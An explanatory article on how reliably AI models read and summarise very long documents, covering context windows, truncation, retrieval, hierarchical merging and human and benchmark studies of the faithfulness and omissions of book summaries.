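# How reliably AI models analyse very long documents, and how to tell users the limits

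## How a model reads a very long document, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now give these models whole books, court files and medical records, and ask for summaries or answers to questions. The reply is equally fluent whether the model received the entire file or a small part of it. Its quality depends on how much of the text reached the model and how well the model used it, and both can fall short when the document is long.

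### Tokens and context windows

Models process text as tokens. A token can be a single character or a short word such as "cat", and longer words break into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for software developers, equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, and a common rule of thumb is about 75. The ratio varies with the text and with the software that splits it, so a word count gives only a rough idea of whether a document will fit.

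A document has to fit into the model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at one time. The window also has to hold the user's question, any standing instructions from the company running the service, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000, with 128,000 for the output. Text outside the window can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training.

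Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, compared the lengths of well-known works with the context windows of current models. The token counts below are theirs, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Work | Words | Tokens | Share of a 200,000-token window | Share of a 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 27,000 | 37,000 | 19% | 4% |
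| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,000 | 64,000 | 32% | 6% |
| *Great Expectations* | 184,000 | 245,000 | 123% | 25% |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 481,000 | 640,000 | 320% | 64% |
| *War and Peace* | 566,000 | 753,000 | 377% | 75% |

The models in their comparison have windows from 200,000 to 1,050,000 tokens. The newest flagship models are at the upper end of this range. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists 1,050,000 tokens for both OpenAI's November model and its predecessor. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same month. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by the input, the model's intermediate reasoning and the answer.

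*War and Peace* therefore fits into any of these three, but not into the 200,000-token models. A product can also offer a smaller window than its model supports. Google, for example, has set the window in its Gemini app at 32,000, 128,000 or one million tokens, depending on the user's subscription. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of book summaries, counts a document as book-length above 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. That is a sensible threshold for "very long", since a typical novel reaches it and the smallest Gemini app window holds less than a third of that many tokens.

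### Five routes from the file to the model

When a user gives an AI system a file, the deployer's software determines what goes into the model's window. The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to users, whether or not it built the model. Its software has five main ways of filling the window, which an invented case helps to compare.

Suppose a county publishes a 600,000-token report of an inquiry into a bridge it had to close. That is about 450,000 words, or 900 pages at Google's ratio of 1,500 pages to a million tokens. A resident uploads the report to an assistant whose model has a 200,000-token window. The assistant reserves 20,000 tokens for its instructions, the question and the answer, leaving 180,000 for the report. Page 100 describes an inspection that found corroded cables. Page 500 records that the county withdrew the money for repairs. An annex on page 850 corrects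 the inspection date.

Truncation is the crudest method. The software cuts the document off at the limit and passes only the text before the cut to the model. The model receives pages 1 to 270, including the material on corrosion, but not the remaining 420,000 tokens (70 percent of the report), which contain all the material on money. Unless the software adds a note about the cut, the only sign that anything is missing may be a sentence that breaks off in the middle, and the model's summary of 270 pages can read just like a summary of 900.

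With retrieval, the software searches the document instead of cutting it. It divides the document into short passages, scores each one on how well it matches the user's question, and gives the model only the best matches. In one set-up, Kim and colleagues gave a model the five most relevant passages from a novel, each up to 256 tokens long. The bridge report would divide into 2,344 passages of that size, and five of them would total 1,280 tokens, about 0.2 percent of the report. A deployer who gave the model a hundred passages of 1,000 tokens each would still be giving it only a sixth of the report.

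With retrieval, the part of the document that the model doesn't see depends on the question. A question about the repair money will probably bring up page 500, because the passage and the question use the same words. The annex on page 850 may say only that "March" in paragraph 41 should read "April". It doesn't mention the bridge or the cable, so a search for the date of the cable inspection has little to match. Searching by meaning instead of by shared words doesn't help much, because the correction makes no sense without the paragraph it corrects. A request to summarise the whole report gives the search even less to match.

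Hierarchical merging takes the whole document past the model in pieces. Kim and colleagues used it to summarise novels, following a procedure that Chang and colleagues had described in 2023:

1. The software splits the text into chunks small enough for the window.
2. The model summarises each chunk separately.
3. The software hands the model several of these summaries together, and the model merges them into one.
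4. The merging repeats until a single summary remains.

The number of steps depends heavily on chunk size. Kim and colleagues used chunks ranging from 2,048 to 180,000 tokens in their experiments. With 180,000-token chunks, the bridge report splits into three full chunks and a fourth of 60,000 tokens. If each summary takes 1,000 tokens, the model merges 4,000 tokens of summary into the final text in one step. With 2,048-token chunks, the same report splits into 293 chunks. If the model can merge four summaries at a time, it needs five rounds of merging, which reduce the 293 summaries to 74, 19, 5, 2 and finally 1. Each round can drop or distort something.

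Coverage of the text, the share of the document that the system read, is 100 percent in this case, but coverage of the content, the share of the document's important material that the output reflects, can be much lower after merging. The model writes the final summary from 4,000 tokens of its own earlier summaries, without access to the report itself. Facts that matter only in combination are especially likely to be lost. The inspection is in the first chunk and the correction to its date is in the fourth, and when the model summarises the fourth chunk it has no information about what paragraph 41 said. Some chat products treat long conversations similarly. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that Claude can summarise earlier messages to make room when a conversation approaches the limit.

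Loading the whole text is the simplest route to describe, but the resident's assistant cannot take it because the text is 600,000 tokens long and the assistant has room for only 180,000. Trying to load too much text can produce an error. *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a developer's post on a Google forum, quotes an error message that gave the maximum as 131,072 tokens, although the documentation listed 1,048,576. Other systems avoid the error by switching to another route.

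A model with a million-token window could take in the entire bridge report, but this would be expensive. At the prices TrustList gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, input costs $8 per million tokens and twice that once a request passes 272,000 tokens, so sending the report costs $9.60 for input alone. Sending five retrieved passages costs about one cent. Storing the report between questions makes later questions much cheaper, but a deployer might still choose retrieval to save money, even for a document that would fit in the window.

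The fifth route is selective reading, in which the document stays in a file and the model decides which parts to open. The model uses tools, which are small programs that can list the headings, search for a word or display a range of pages. Belcak and colleagues observe that any task with a long input can take this form. On the bridge report, the model might read a table of contents, search for "cable" and "funding", and open ten sections of 9,000 tokens each. That is 90,000 of the report's 600,000 tokens, or 15 percent, and the model does not read the rest. Google offers something similar for video. A one-hour lecture that takes about 1.08 million tokens in full might take 108,000 when the model loads only the images, sound and transcript it needs.

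Unlike retrieval, this lets the model react to what it finds. After reading page 500 it might look for the inspection, and after reading paragraph 41 it might check the annexes for corrections. It can also read more than fits in one context window by taking notes as it goes. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, has an experimental feature that, according to InfoQ (2026), keeps notes from one context window to the next and leaves the earlier windows open to search. Four windows would be enough for the whole bridge report, but the model might stop after ten sections if it concludes, without having read the remaining pages, that it has the answer.

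### Inaccuracy, omission and fabrication

Whatever the route, the output can go wrong in three ways. Suppose page 500 of the bridge report reads:

> Inspectors found corrosion in two of the bridge's eight cables in March 2019. The county approved repairs in June. In September it withdrew the money, and no repairs took place.

A claim is faithful if the source document supports it. An inaccuracy misstates something the document discusses, such as "Inspectors found corrosion in all eight cables" when the report says two. A fabrication is a specific claim with no basis in the document, such as "The chief engineer warned in writing that the bridge would fail" when the report contains no such warning. An omission is something important in the source that the summary or answer leaves out. "Inspectors found corrosion in two cables in March 2019, and the county approved repairs in June" contains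 only faithful claims, but if the report also says the repairs were never made, leaving that out will lead most readers to believe that somebody repaired the bridge.

These kinds of error are less clearly separated in practice. Kim and colleagues asked readers to mark each claim in a summary as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The "unfaithful" label covered both fabrications and inaccuracies. For example, one claim received this label because no part of the novel showed the admiration that the summary attributed to a character. The labels applied only to claims that appeared in the summary, so readers described omissions separately, in comments on the summary as a whole.

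Anyone who uses a summary faces the same asymmetry. When a summary states a claim, the reader knows what to look for. A resident who doubts that all eight cables had corroded can search the report for "corrosion" and settle the matter in a few minutes. Fabrications take more work to check, because a reader who finds no written warning on one page has to consider the others, though a search for "chief engineer" will narrow them down. Broad statements, such as one about the general culture of the county's highways department, may rest on the whole report rather than any particular page. Even a check that seems to succeed can mislead. For example, page 500 gives the date as March 2019, but the annex on page 850 changes it to April.

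Readers can't easily find what a summary leaves out, because they have no word to search for. To discover that the summary left out the withdrawn money, the resident would have to know already that the county withdrew it, or read the whole report, which takes 30 hours at 250 words a minute and is what people ask for summaries to avoid. Linking each sentence of a summary to its source page makes the stated claims easier to check, but doesn't help with pages that no sentence mentions.

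### Four causes of the same poor answer

Suppose page 500 also names the official who withdrew the money. The resident asks the assistant who it was, and the assistant replies that the report does not name the official. This mistake could have at least four causes.

The model may not have received the document's text. The upload may have failed, or the file may have been a scan (a set of page images) from which the software extracted no text. The model then has little more than a file name and a question, and if it answers anyway, it is guessing. Users may not notice this failure with a famous book because, as Kim and colleagues point out, models were probably trained on the book and summaries of it. A correct account of *Great Expectations* is therefore weak evidence that the model received the file.

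Alternatively, the model may have read only part of the report. It would give the same reply if the report was cut off at page 270, or if a search ranked page 500 too low to include it. Google warns Gemini users that when files exceed the context window, responses may not take all the content into account, or may miss connections and details.

A third possibility is that the whole report was in the window and the model used it badly. It may have missed the name among 600,000 tokens, or failed to connect an official on page 500 with a job title on page 499. This looks the same to the resident as a partial reading, but a larger window would help only if the report had not fit.

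Partial reading and poor use of the text are both capacity limits. They come from the size of the window or the file, from cost, or from the model's ability, and they would affect any text of the same length and complexity in the same way. The fourth cause is a content filter, a check that blocks or removes text because of what it contains. The assistant might have one that removes the names of private individuals. Current products do have content filters, though these mostly concern dangerous knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, can decline a request, and developers' software must handle refusals separately.

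A rule about content can lead to a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic lists a chat window of 500,000 tokens. A 600,000-token document would not fit in that window, so a rule about content could, in principle, also limit how long a document the model can read.

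The deployer can tell these causes apart. Google lets developers count the tokens in a request before they send it, and afterwards reports how many tokens the model took in. For the bridge report, a count near zero means that the text never arrived, and a count of 180,000 points to truncation. If the count is 600,000, the remaining possible causes are poor use of the text and a filter, and a log of the filter's actions would show which it was. The resident has none of these records, only a one-sentence answer that would also be correct if the report named nobody. If she already distrusts the county, she may well conclude that someone removed the name.

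## Book summaries checked by people who had read the books

Only someone who knows the whole document can judge how much of a summary is true and what it leaves out. Reading a book takes many hours, so earlier studies of book summaries mostly judged qualities that can be assessed from the summary alone, such as coherence. Kim and colleagues avoided the extra reading by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. They tested models from February 2024, which newer ones have long since replaced, but nobody appears to have published an equally close check of book summaries since.

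### How the readers worked

The researchers recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked which recent books they had read. They chose 26 of these books, with an average length of 121,000 tokens. Five are shorter than 100,000 tokens, and the longest is 244,000. Nearly all are novels from 2023 and 2024, many of them romances, fantasies or thrillers, though two are older and one is non-fiction. Choosing recent books made it much less likely that a model was drawing on its training, as it can with a famous novel.

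Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging. Four were commercial: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fifth, Mixtral, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The summaries averaged about 600 tokens, half a percent of the book's length.

A sentence in a summary can contain both true and false statements, so GPT-4 split each summary into single claims that a reader could judge separately. Claude 3 Opus, for example, began its summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* with a sentence about a young writer who works at a newspaper and competes with a rival for a columnist's job. GPT-4 turned this into one claim about where she works and another about the competition. It also replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense out of context. The researchers compared a random sample of 100 claims with the summaries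 and found nothing added or distorted. They also checked 20 summaries for omissions and found that GPT-4 had dropped 3.8 percent of the sentences, most of them generic remarks.

The readers then labelled every claim about their book and gave reasons, with quotations where they could find them. They could search the full text on screen. A reader spent about 11 hours on five summaries of one book and was paid $200. In total, the readers labelled 3,158 claims in 130 summaries, at a cost of $5,200.

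For two of the books, the researchers found a second reader, who gave the same label as the first on 91 percent of 115 claims. That is good agreement for judgements about fiction, but the remaining disagreement makes a gap of a few points between two models weak evidence that one is better.

### How often the summaries were wrong

The last column below multiplies the average number of claims in a summary by the share that readers did not rate faithful.

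| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Claims per summary | Rated faithful | Rated unfaithful | Claims per summary not rated faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 22.9 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 21.7 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 23.2 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 6.6 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 27.5 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 8.6 |

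Even the best model therefore made about two claims in every 23 that its reader would not fully accept. Most of these were partly supported. Readers called about one claim plainly unfaithful for every two Claude 3 Opus summaries, and about three for every Mixtral summary.

Even with 91 percent of claims faithful, a summary of 23 claims would have no errors only about 11 percent of the time if errors fell at random (0.909 to the power of 23). The actual share was lower, as only four of the 130 summaries (five according to another passage of the paper) had every claim rated faithful. None of the four came from Claude 3 Opus. In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong.

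The researchers could classify 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39 percent misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32 percent misdescribed an event. Others got wrong a cause, a character's inner life, or a general feature of the book such as its narrative order. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* says a young man's father presses him to join the family business, but in the novel the father bribes people to get his son the job he wants. For half of these claims, no single passage was enough to prove the error, and readers had to infer it from their knowledge of the story. A keyword search, the obvious check for anyone who has not read the book, would often miss such errors.

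Some errors came from the acknowledgements, author biographies and other material at the front and back of each book, which the researchers had left in. This material affected between 19 and 35 percent of the summaries from every model except Claude 3 Opus. One summary gave a novel set in a non-modern world a theme about the digital age, based only on a mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the file. Claude 3 Opus avoided such errors, but for two books it declined to merge its partial summaries because they did not form a coherent story, so its percentages cover 24 books. A user in this situation would get no summary, for a reason unrelated to the book's length or a content filter.

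### What the readers missed

Readers complained in their general comments of important omissions in 52 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, 65 percent for both GPT-4 and Mixtral, 81 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 85 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus also did best on faithfulness. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in almost a quarter of theirs. These figures count summaries with at least one complaint, so they don't measure how much was missing from each.

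Readers also found that at least 20 percent of the Claude 3 Opus summaries, and 8 percent of those by GPT-4 Turbo, had too much about the end of the book and too little about the beginning. These two models worked with large chunks, often the entire book at once, so merging is an unlikely cause. Kim and colleagues suspect a difficulty with long inputs, but their evidence is a handful of comments. The 150-novel comparison in the next section is a better guide to which parts of a book summaries cover least.

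These results don't show how much of the error is due to length, because the models also differed in ability, chunk size and number of merging steps. The closest to a fair comparison is between GPT-4, with chunks of 2,048 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo, with chunks of 100,000. Their faithful shares were almost the same, although readers complained of omissions more often with the larger chunks. Because they are different models, chunk size may still have made a difference. The study also didn't include short texts or summaries by human writers. Some of Claude 3 Opus's two errors per summary might also appear in a summary of a ten-page story.

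### Why a second model could not do the checking

Human checking costs $40 a summary, which is too expensive to repeat every time a developer changes a model, so the researchers tried to automate it. They gave a model one claim at a time, with some evidence from the book, and asked whether the claim was true. The test covered 723 claims about seven of the shorter books. The readers had rated 654 of these claims faithful and 69 unfaithful.

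With numbers that lopsided, ordinary accuracy is useless. A checker that approved everything would be right 90 percent of the time and catch no errors. The researchers used the F1 score instead, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the claims flagged as false that really are false, and recall is the share of the false claims that the checker flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

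The score is high only when both rates are high. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its context window, scored 58.2 out of 100 on the unfaithful claims. A checker would score about the same if it caught 40 of 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 29 faithful ones.

The other arrangements did worse. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 with the whole book and 25 with five retrieved passages. It scored 26 with the quotations the readers had picked, probably because a short quotation full of pronouns is hard to understand without knowing the story. About three quarters of the false claims that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo passed as true needed evidence from several parts of the book. The Claude 3 Opus run cost about $1,070, or $1.48 a claim, only slightly less than the $1.65 a claim for human readers.

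Automatic checkers have improved since, but mostly on shorter texts. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) tests one such checker on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims against a source text. The checker's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was between 78.5 and 80.5 percent. That is level with the best published systems, and random guessing would score 50 percent. The checker still made about one mistake in five, with the relevant text supplied. Two checkers can also get the same score by making opposite mistakes, one accepting unsupported claims and the other rejecting supported ones.

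One way to make checking a book summary easier is to show the checker only part of the book. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to compare each sentence of a summary with an excerpt from the novel and sort any error into a category, such as a wrong name or a fact not in the text. This suits claims about a single scene. It is less promising for indirect errors, which made up half of the errors in the novels study, because the evidence for them was scattered through the book.

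### Judging a whole summary at once

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives good reason not to ask people for a single verdict on each summary, though that would be quicker. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that people instead pass a summary if most of it is right, and tested this on four sets of short summaries that already had human verdicts. Five models scored every sentence separately. The researchers compared the human verdicts with the lowest sentence score in each summary, which follows the strict definition, and with the average score.

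On two of the sets, the human verdicts followed the average more closely than the minimum with all five models as judges. On the other two, this was true with three of the five. The researchers also looked at summaries that people had passed as faithful although all five models objected to some sentence. In one set, these made up 40 percent of the summaries people had passed, and on inspection 22 of 28 disputed sentences were wrong. That set comes from LLM-AggreFact, so some of the mistakes attributed to today's automatic checkers may be errors in the human labels.

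The same thing seems to have happened in the novels study, though Zhang and colleagues did not test books. When readers commented on whole summaries, they raised doubts about accuracy in roughly 73 percent of cases. When the same readers had checked individual claims, they had found at least one that was not fully faithful in at least 96 percent of the summaries. Some of the difference must come from minor faults that readers thought not worth mentioning, but a user who skims a summary and finds it sound is also judging it as a whole, usually without having read the book.

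*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of human and model summaries, also relies on overall ratings, but it rates several qualities separately. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models against human writers. Three paid raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and ranked it against the others. They ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 percent of pairings, depending on the model. They also rated it more informative and more faithful, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly higher scores for coherence. When the models judged the summaries, excluding their own, they ranked the human ones higher even more often.

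That result goes against earlier studies in which people preferred summaries written by models. Liu and colleagues argue that asking people only which summary they prefer favours fluent prose and hides gaps in content, which fits the averaging that Zhang and colleagues describe. The evidence for very long documents is limited, however, because only one of the five collections contains ultra-long texts and the published gaps are averages over all five. The raters were also crowd workers scoring on a scale, not people who had read a whole book and checked the summary claim by claim.

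No human evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to match the 2024 study's design with current models, so we have no up-to-date figure to compare with Claude 3 Opus's two errors in 23 claims. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, attribute the small scale of tests based on novels to the cost of annotating long texts by hand. Yet the 2024 study's $5,200 is not much for a company that sells access to these models. Finding readers may be harder, since each new generation of models has to be tested on books published too late to be in its training data.

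### Pairs of true and false claims

Checking a claim against a whole book is also a good test of how well a model reads, and several of the same researchers soon built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) around it, called NoCha. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) describe it in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They had 23 readers write 1,001 pairs of claims about books they knew, 63 new and four classic. The books averaged 127,000 tokens. For each pair, a reader wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same point, changing as little as possible.

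One pair of claims is about Nusis, a character in a fantasy novel, and an object known as a reagents key. In the true claim she cannot work out what type of portal the key opens, and in the false claim she can. She fails because the object is really the cure for a poison. A model that has followed the plot will label both claims correctly, but one that only finds a passage about Nusis and her skills could easily accept either.

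The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get half of the single claims right but only a quarter of the pairs. A model that always answered "false" would also get half of the single claims right, but no pairs. The 2024 results show that real models do tend to favour one label or the other.

| Model | True claims labelled correctly | False claims labelled correctly | Pairs correct |
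|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |

All five open-weight models scored worse than random guessing. Other people who had read the books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the original label on 148, or 97 percent. That figure is for single claims, so the fair comparison is with the first two columns, where the best model averaged 77 percent.

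Not all the rows cover the same books, because each model was tested only on those that fit its context window. A content filter also blocked the two Gemini models in about 48 percent of cases, returning an error about prohibited content that Karpinska and colleagues attributed to copyright. On the 354 pairs that all six models completed, GPT-4o still came first, with 58 percent.

Accuracy depended heavily on how widely the evidence was spread through the book. For a sample of 121 pairs, readers noted whether judging the pair required one or two sentences, a longer passage, or the whole book. The commercial models got 60 percent of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, 48 percent when a longer passage was needed, and 42 percent when the whole book was needed. Nearly half of the sample required the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40 percent here, although it had scored 100 percent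 on a popular test that asks models to find one unrelated sentence hidden in a long text. The gap suggests that developers who advertise scores on such tests are measuring a much easier skill.

Retrieval showed the same pattern. Given five excerpts from the book instead of the full text, GPT-4o got only 28 percent of pairs right. With 50 excerpts, on average 17 percent of the book, it got 50 percent right, not far below its score with the full text. But among the sampled pairs, it got 73 percent of those that depend on a sentence or two and 41 percent of those that need the whole book.

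A correct label did not always mean the model had understood. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they knew. The explanations were faulty for 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's correct answers, 22 percent of GPT-4o's and 66 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim about a thriller but supported its answer with an invented quotation in which one character seizes another by the neck. The attack is not in the book either. A user who asks for evidence can therefore get a made-up quotation even when the answer is correct.

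The researchers used four collections of short stories to test the effect of length. They asked about a story first with only that story in the context window, and then with the whole collection of about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by as much as 44.5 points with the whole collection. The Gemini models' scores held fairly steady, so not every model had this weakness.

The top score has since risen from 55.8 percent of pairs in the original paper to 67.4 percent, which Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report for OpenAI's o1-preview in *CLIPPER*. That is the newest result on the full benchmark in the published papers, which seem to contain none for a model from 2026. Their experiment also shows that scores depend heavily on who writes the claims. They trained a small open-weight model on thousands of claims that other models had written from chapter outlines. Its score on new claims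 of this kind rose from 28 to 76 percent, but its score on the human-written pairs rose only from 17 to 32 percent. Human readers often write about details that an outline leaves out.

*Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 56 percent for a small model given a summary of the book along with retrieved passages. That figure should not be compared with the 67 percent, because it comes only from the benchmark's public sample, which consists of out-of-copyright classics that models were probably trained on. *SagaScale* (2026), a different test that uses questions about full-length novels instead of paired claims, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 79.6 percent with the whole text in its window and 50.1 percent with simple retrieval. Models evidently answer questions about whole novels much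 better than chance, and better when they have the full text, but on that test a strong model still got about one question in five wrong.

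## Which parts of a novel a summary leaves out

Tests like these show whether a model can judge a claim or answer a question that someone else has chosen, but to write a summary, the model has to choose what to include. Readers in the 2024 study complained of important omissions in at least half of every model's summaries, but their comments don't show where in the books the missing material was. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) looked into this with much newer models by comparing their summaries of 150 novels, chapter by chapter, with the plot summaries on Wikipedia.

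### Matching sentences to chapters

The novels are out of copyright and average 147,000 tokens, with the longest at 488,000. All nine models in the study have context windows above 500,000 tokens, so every book fitted whole. Truncation, retrieval and merging therefore did not cause any of the summaries' omissions.

Each model summarised each novel four times, which makes 5,400 summaries. Twice it received the full text, once with Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries and once without. The other two times it received only the title and author, again with and without the guidelines. The researchers then mapped every summary, including Wikipedia's, onto its book:

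1. Software splits the novel into chapters and the summary into numbered sentences.
2. A matching model receives the whole summary and one chapter. For each sentence, it answers whether the sentence describes something that happens in that chapter.
3. The software repeats this for every chapter, so a sentence can match one chapter, several or none.
4. The number of sentences matched to each chapter shows where the summary spends its words.

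Wikipedia's summary of the vampire story *Carmilla*, for example, includes a sentence about Laura finding an old portrait that looks exactly like her guest. That sentence describes a single scene, whereas a sentence about Laura and her guest becoming close friends could match several chapters.

The researchers gave the matching model one chapter at a time because a whole novel might have caused the failures they wanted to study. With 32 chapters in an average book, this took roughly 178,000 requests, so they chose a cheap model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120b. To test it, they had two experts match the Wikipedia summaries of four novels by hand. Measured against the 172 matches the experts agreed on, GPT-OSS had an F1 score of 80, which is what a matcher would get if a fifth of its matches were wrong and it missed a fifth of the true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88, and a simple comparison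 of shared words scored 22.

The experts didn't always agree with each other at first. Most sentences don't describe most chapters, so two people who answered "no" nearly every time would agree often without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts averaged 0.74. If chance would have produced 80 percent agreement, for instance, a kappa of 0.74 would mean they agreed on about 95 percent of decisions.

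### Skipped chapters

The table averages the results over all nine models. Position runs from 0 for the start of the book to 1 for the end.

| Summaries | Length (tokens) | Chapters skipped | Sentences matching no chapter | Average position of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 990 | 22% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Models, full text | 763 | 27% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Models, full text and guidelines | 860 | 27% | 7% | 0.56 |
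| Models, title only | 477 | 42% | 23% | 0.53 |
| Models, title and guidelines | 439 | 42% | 24% | 0.53 |

When given the full text, the models skipped a share of chapters only five percentage points higher than Wikipedia's editors did, and the models' summaries were shorter. The differences between models were much larger. The next table averages each model's results over four prompts, two of which supplied no text, so most of these models would probably skip fewer chapters if they always had the book.

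| Summaries | Length (tokens) | Chapters skipped | Average position of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia | 990 | 22% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 451 | 29% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,257 | 35% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35b) | 506 | 36% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27b) | 469 | 38% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7b) | 225 | 43% | 0.55 |
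| GLM 4 (9b) | 332 | 44% | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 591 | 45% | 0.54 |

GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than Wikipedia's summaries did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped about as many, in summaries 30 percent shorter. Length explains only some of the differences. A 225-token summary has little room for 32 chapters, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the longest summaries and still skipped 35 percent of the chapters.

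A low figure doesn't necessarily mean detailed coverage. Sentences by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched an average of 3.4 chapters each, compared with 2.0 for sentences from Wikipedia. One broad sentence about a character's years of hardship can count as covering four chapters without reporting anything specific from them.

### What the models knew without the book

Given only a title and an author, the models wrote summaries that matched 58 percent of the chapters. They had learned these plots in training, but they weren't just repeating Wikipedia. Their wording overlapped with Wikipedia's summaries only slightly more than Wikipedia's summaries of different novels overlap with each other.

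A summary of a famous book can therefore look plausible even if the upload failed. But when models were given only a title, almost a quarter of the sentences in their summaries matched no chapter. Some of Wikipedia's sentences didn't match either, often because they gave background such as the year a story is set. Some of the models' unmatched sentences, however, were fabrications, especially those from the smaller models.

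Memory of the novels may also have helped the models when they had the full text. They would have no such memory of a new novel or a private report, so they may skip more than 27 percent of the chapters in the documents that people most need summarised.

### The pull towards endings

Supplying the text made the model summaries more like Wikipedia's on most measures, but not in their emphasis on endings. Wikipedia's summaries lean slightly towards the second half of the book, with an average position of 0.54. The models' average was close to that when they worked from memory with only the title, but 0.57 when they had the full text. Skewness, which is negative when matches are concentrated late in the book, was −0.06 for Wikipedia, −0.02 for models with only the title and −0.18 for models with the full text.

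A shift of 0.03 is only about one chapter in a novel of 32, but the average doesn't show how concentrated the extra attention is. Moving 6 percent of a summary's matches from the exact middle of a book to its very end would produce the same shift. Hicke and colleagues plotted the matches along the length of the novels and found a visible spike in the last part for every model except Llama 4 Scout. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came closest to Wikipedia in the number of chapters they skipped, leaned most strongly towards the end.

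The cause is unclear. The request to summarise came after the novel in every full-text prompt, so the ending was the part of the book closest to the instruction. Putting the request first would easily test whether that matters. The researchers instead examined attention in one small model, Qwen 3.5 (9b), on four novels. Attention is the mechanism by which a model gives some of the preceding text more weight than the rest as it writes each word. For about 90 percent of the summary sentences on *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, the figure was only about 30 percent. The small model evidently had trouble locating the relevant chapter in a long book, but that doesn't explain why the larger models favour the end.

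### Which conclusions hold up

Wikipedia is one reasonable benchmark for what people consider important, but volunteers write its summaries under house guidelines, and a teacher or critic might choose differently. Wikipedia's summaries themselves skip 22 percent of chapters. A chapter of scenery may deserve no mention, and nobody in this study judged whether the skipped chapters mattered. The skipping figures therefore measure how many chapters a summary covers, but don't measure how often it leaves out something a reader needed.

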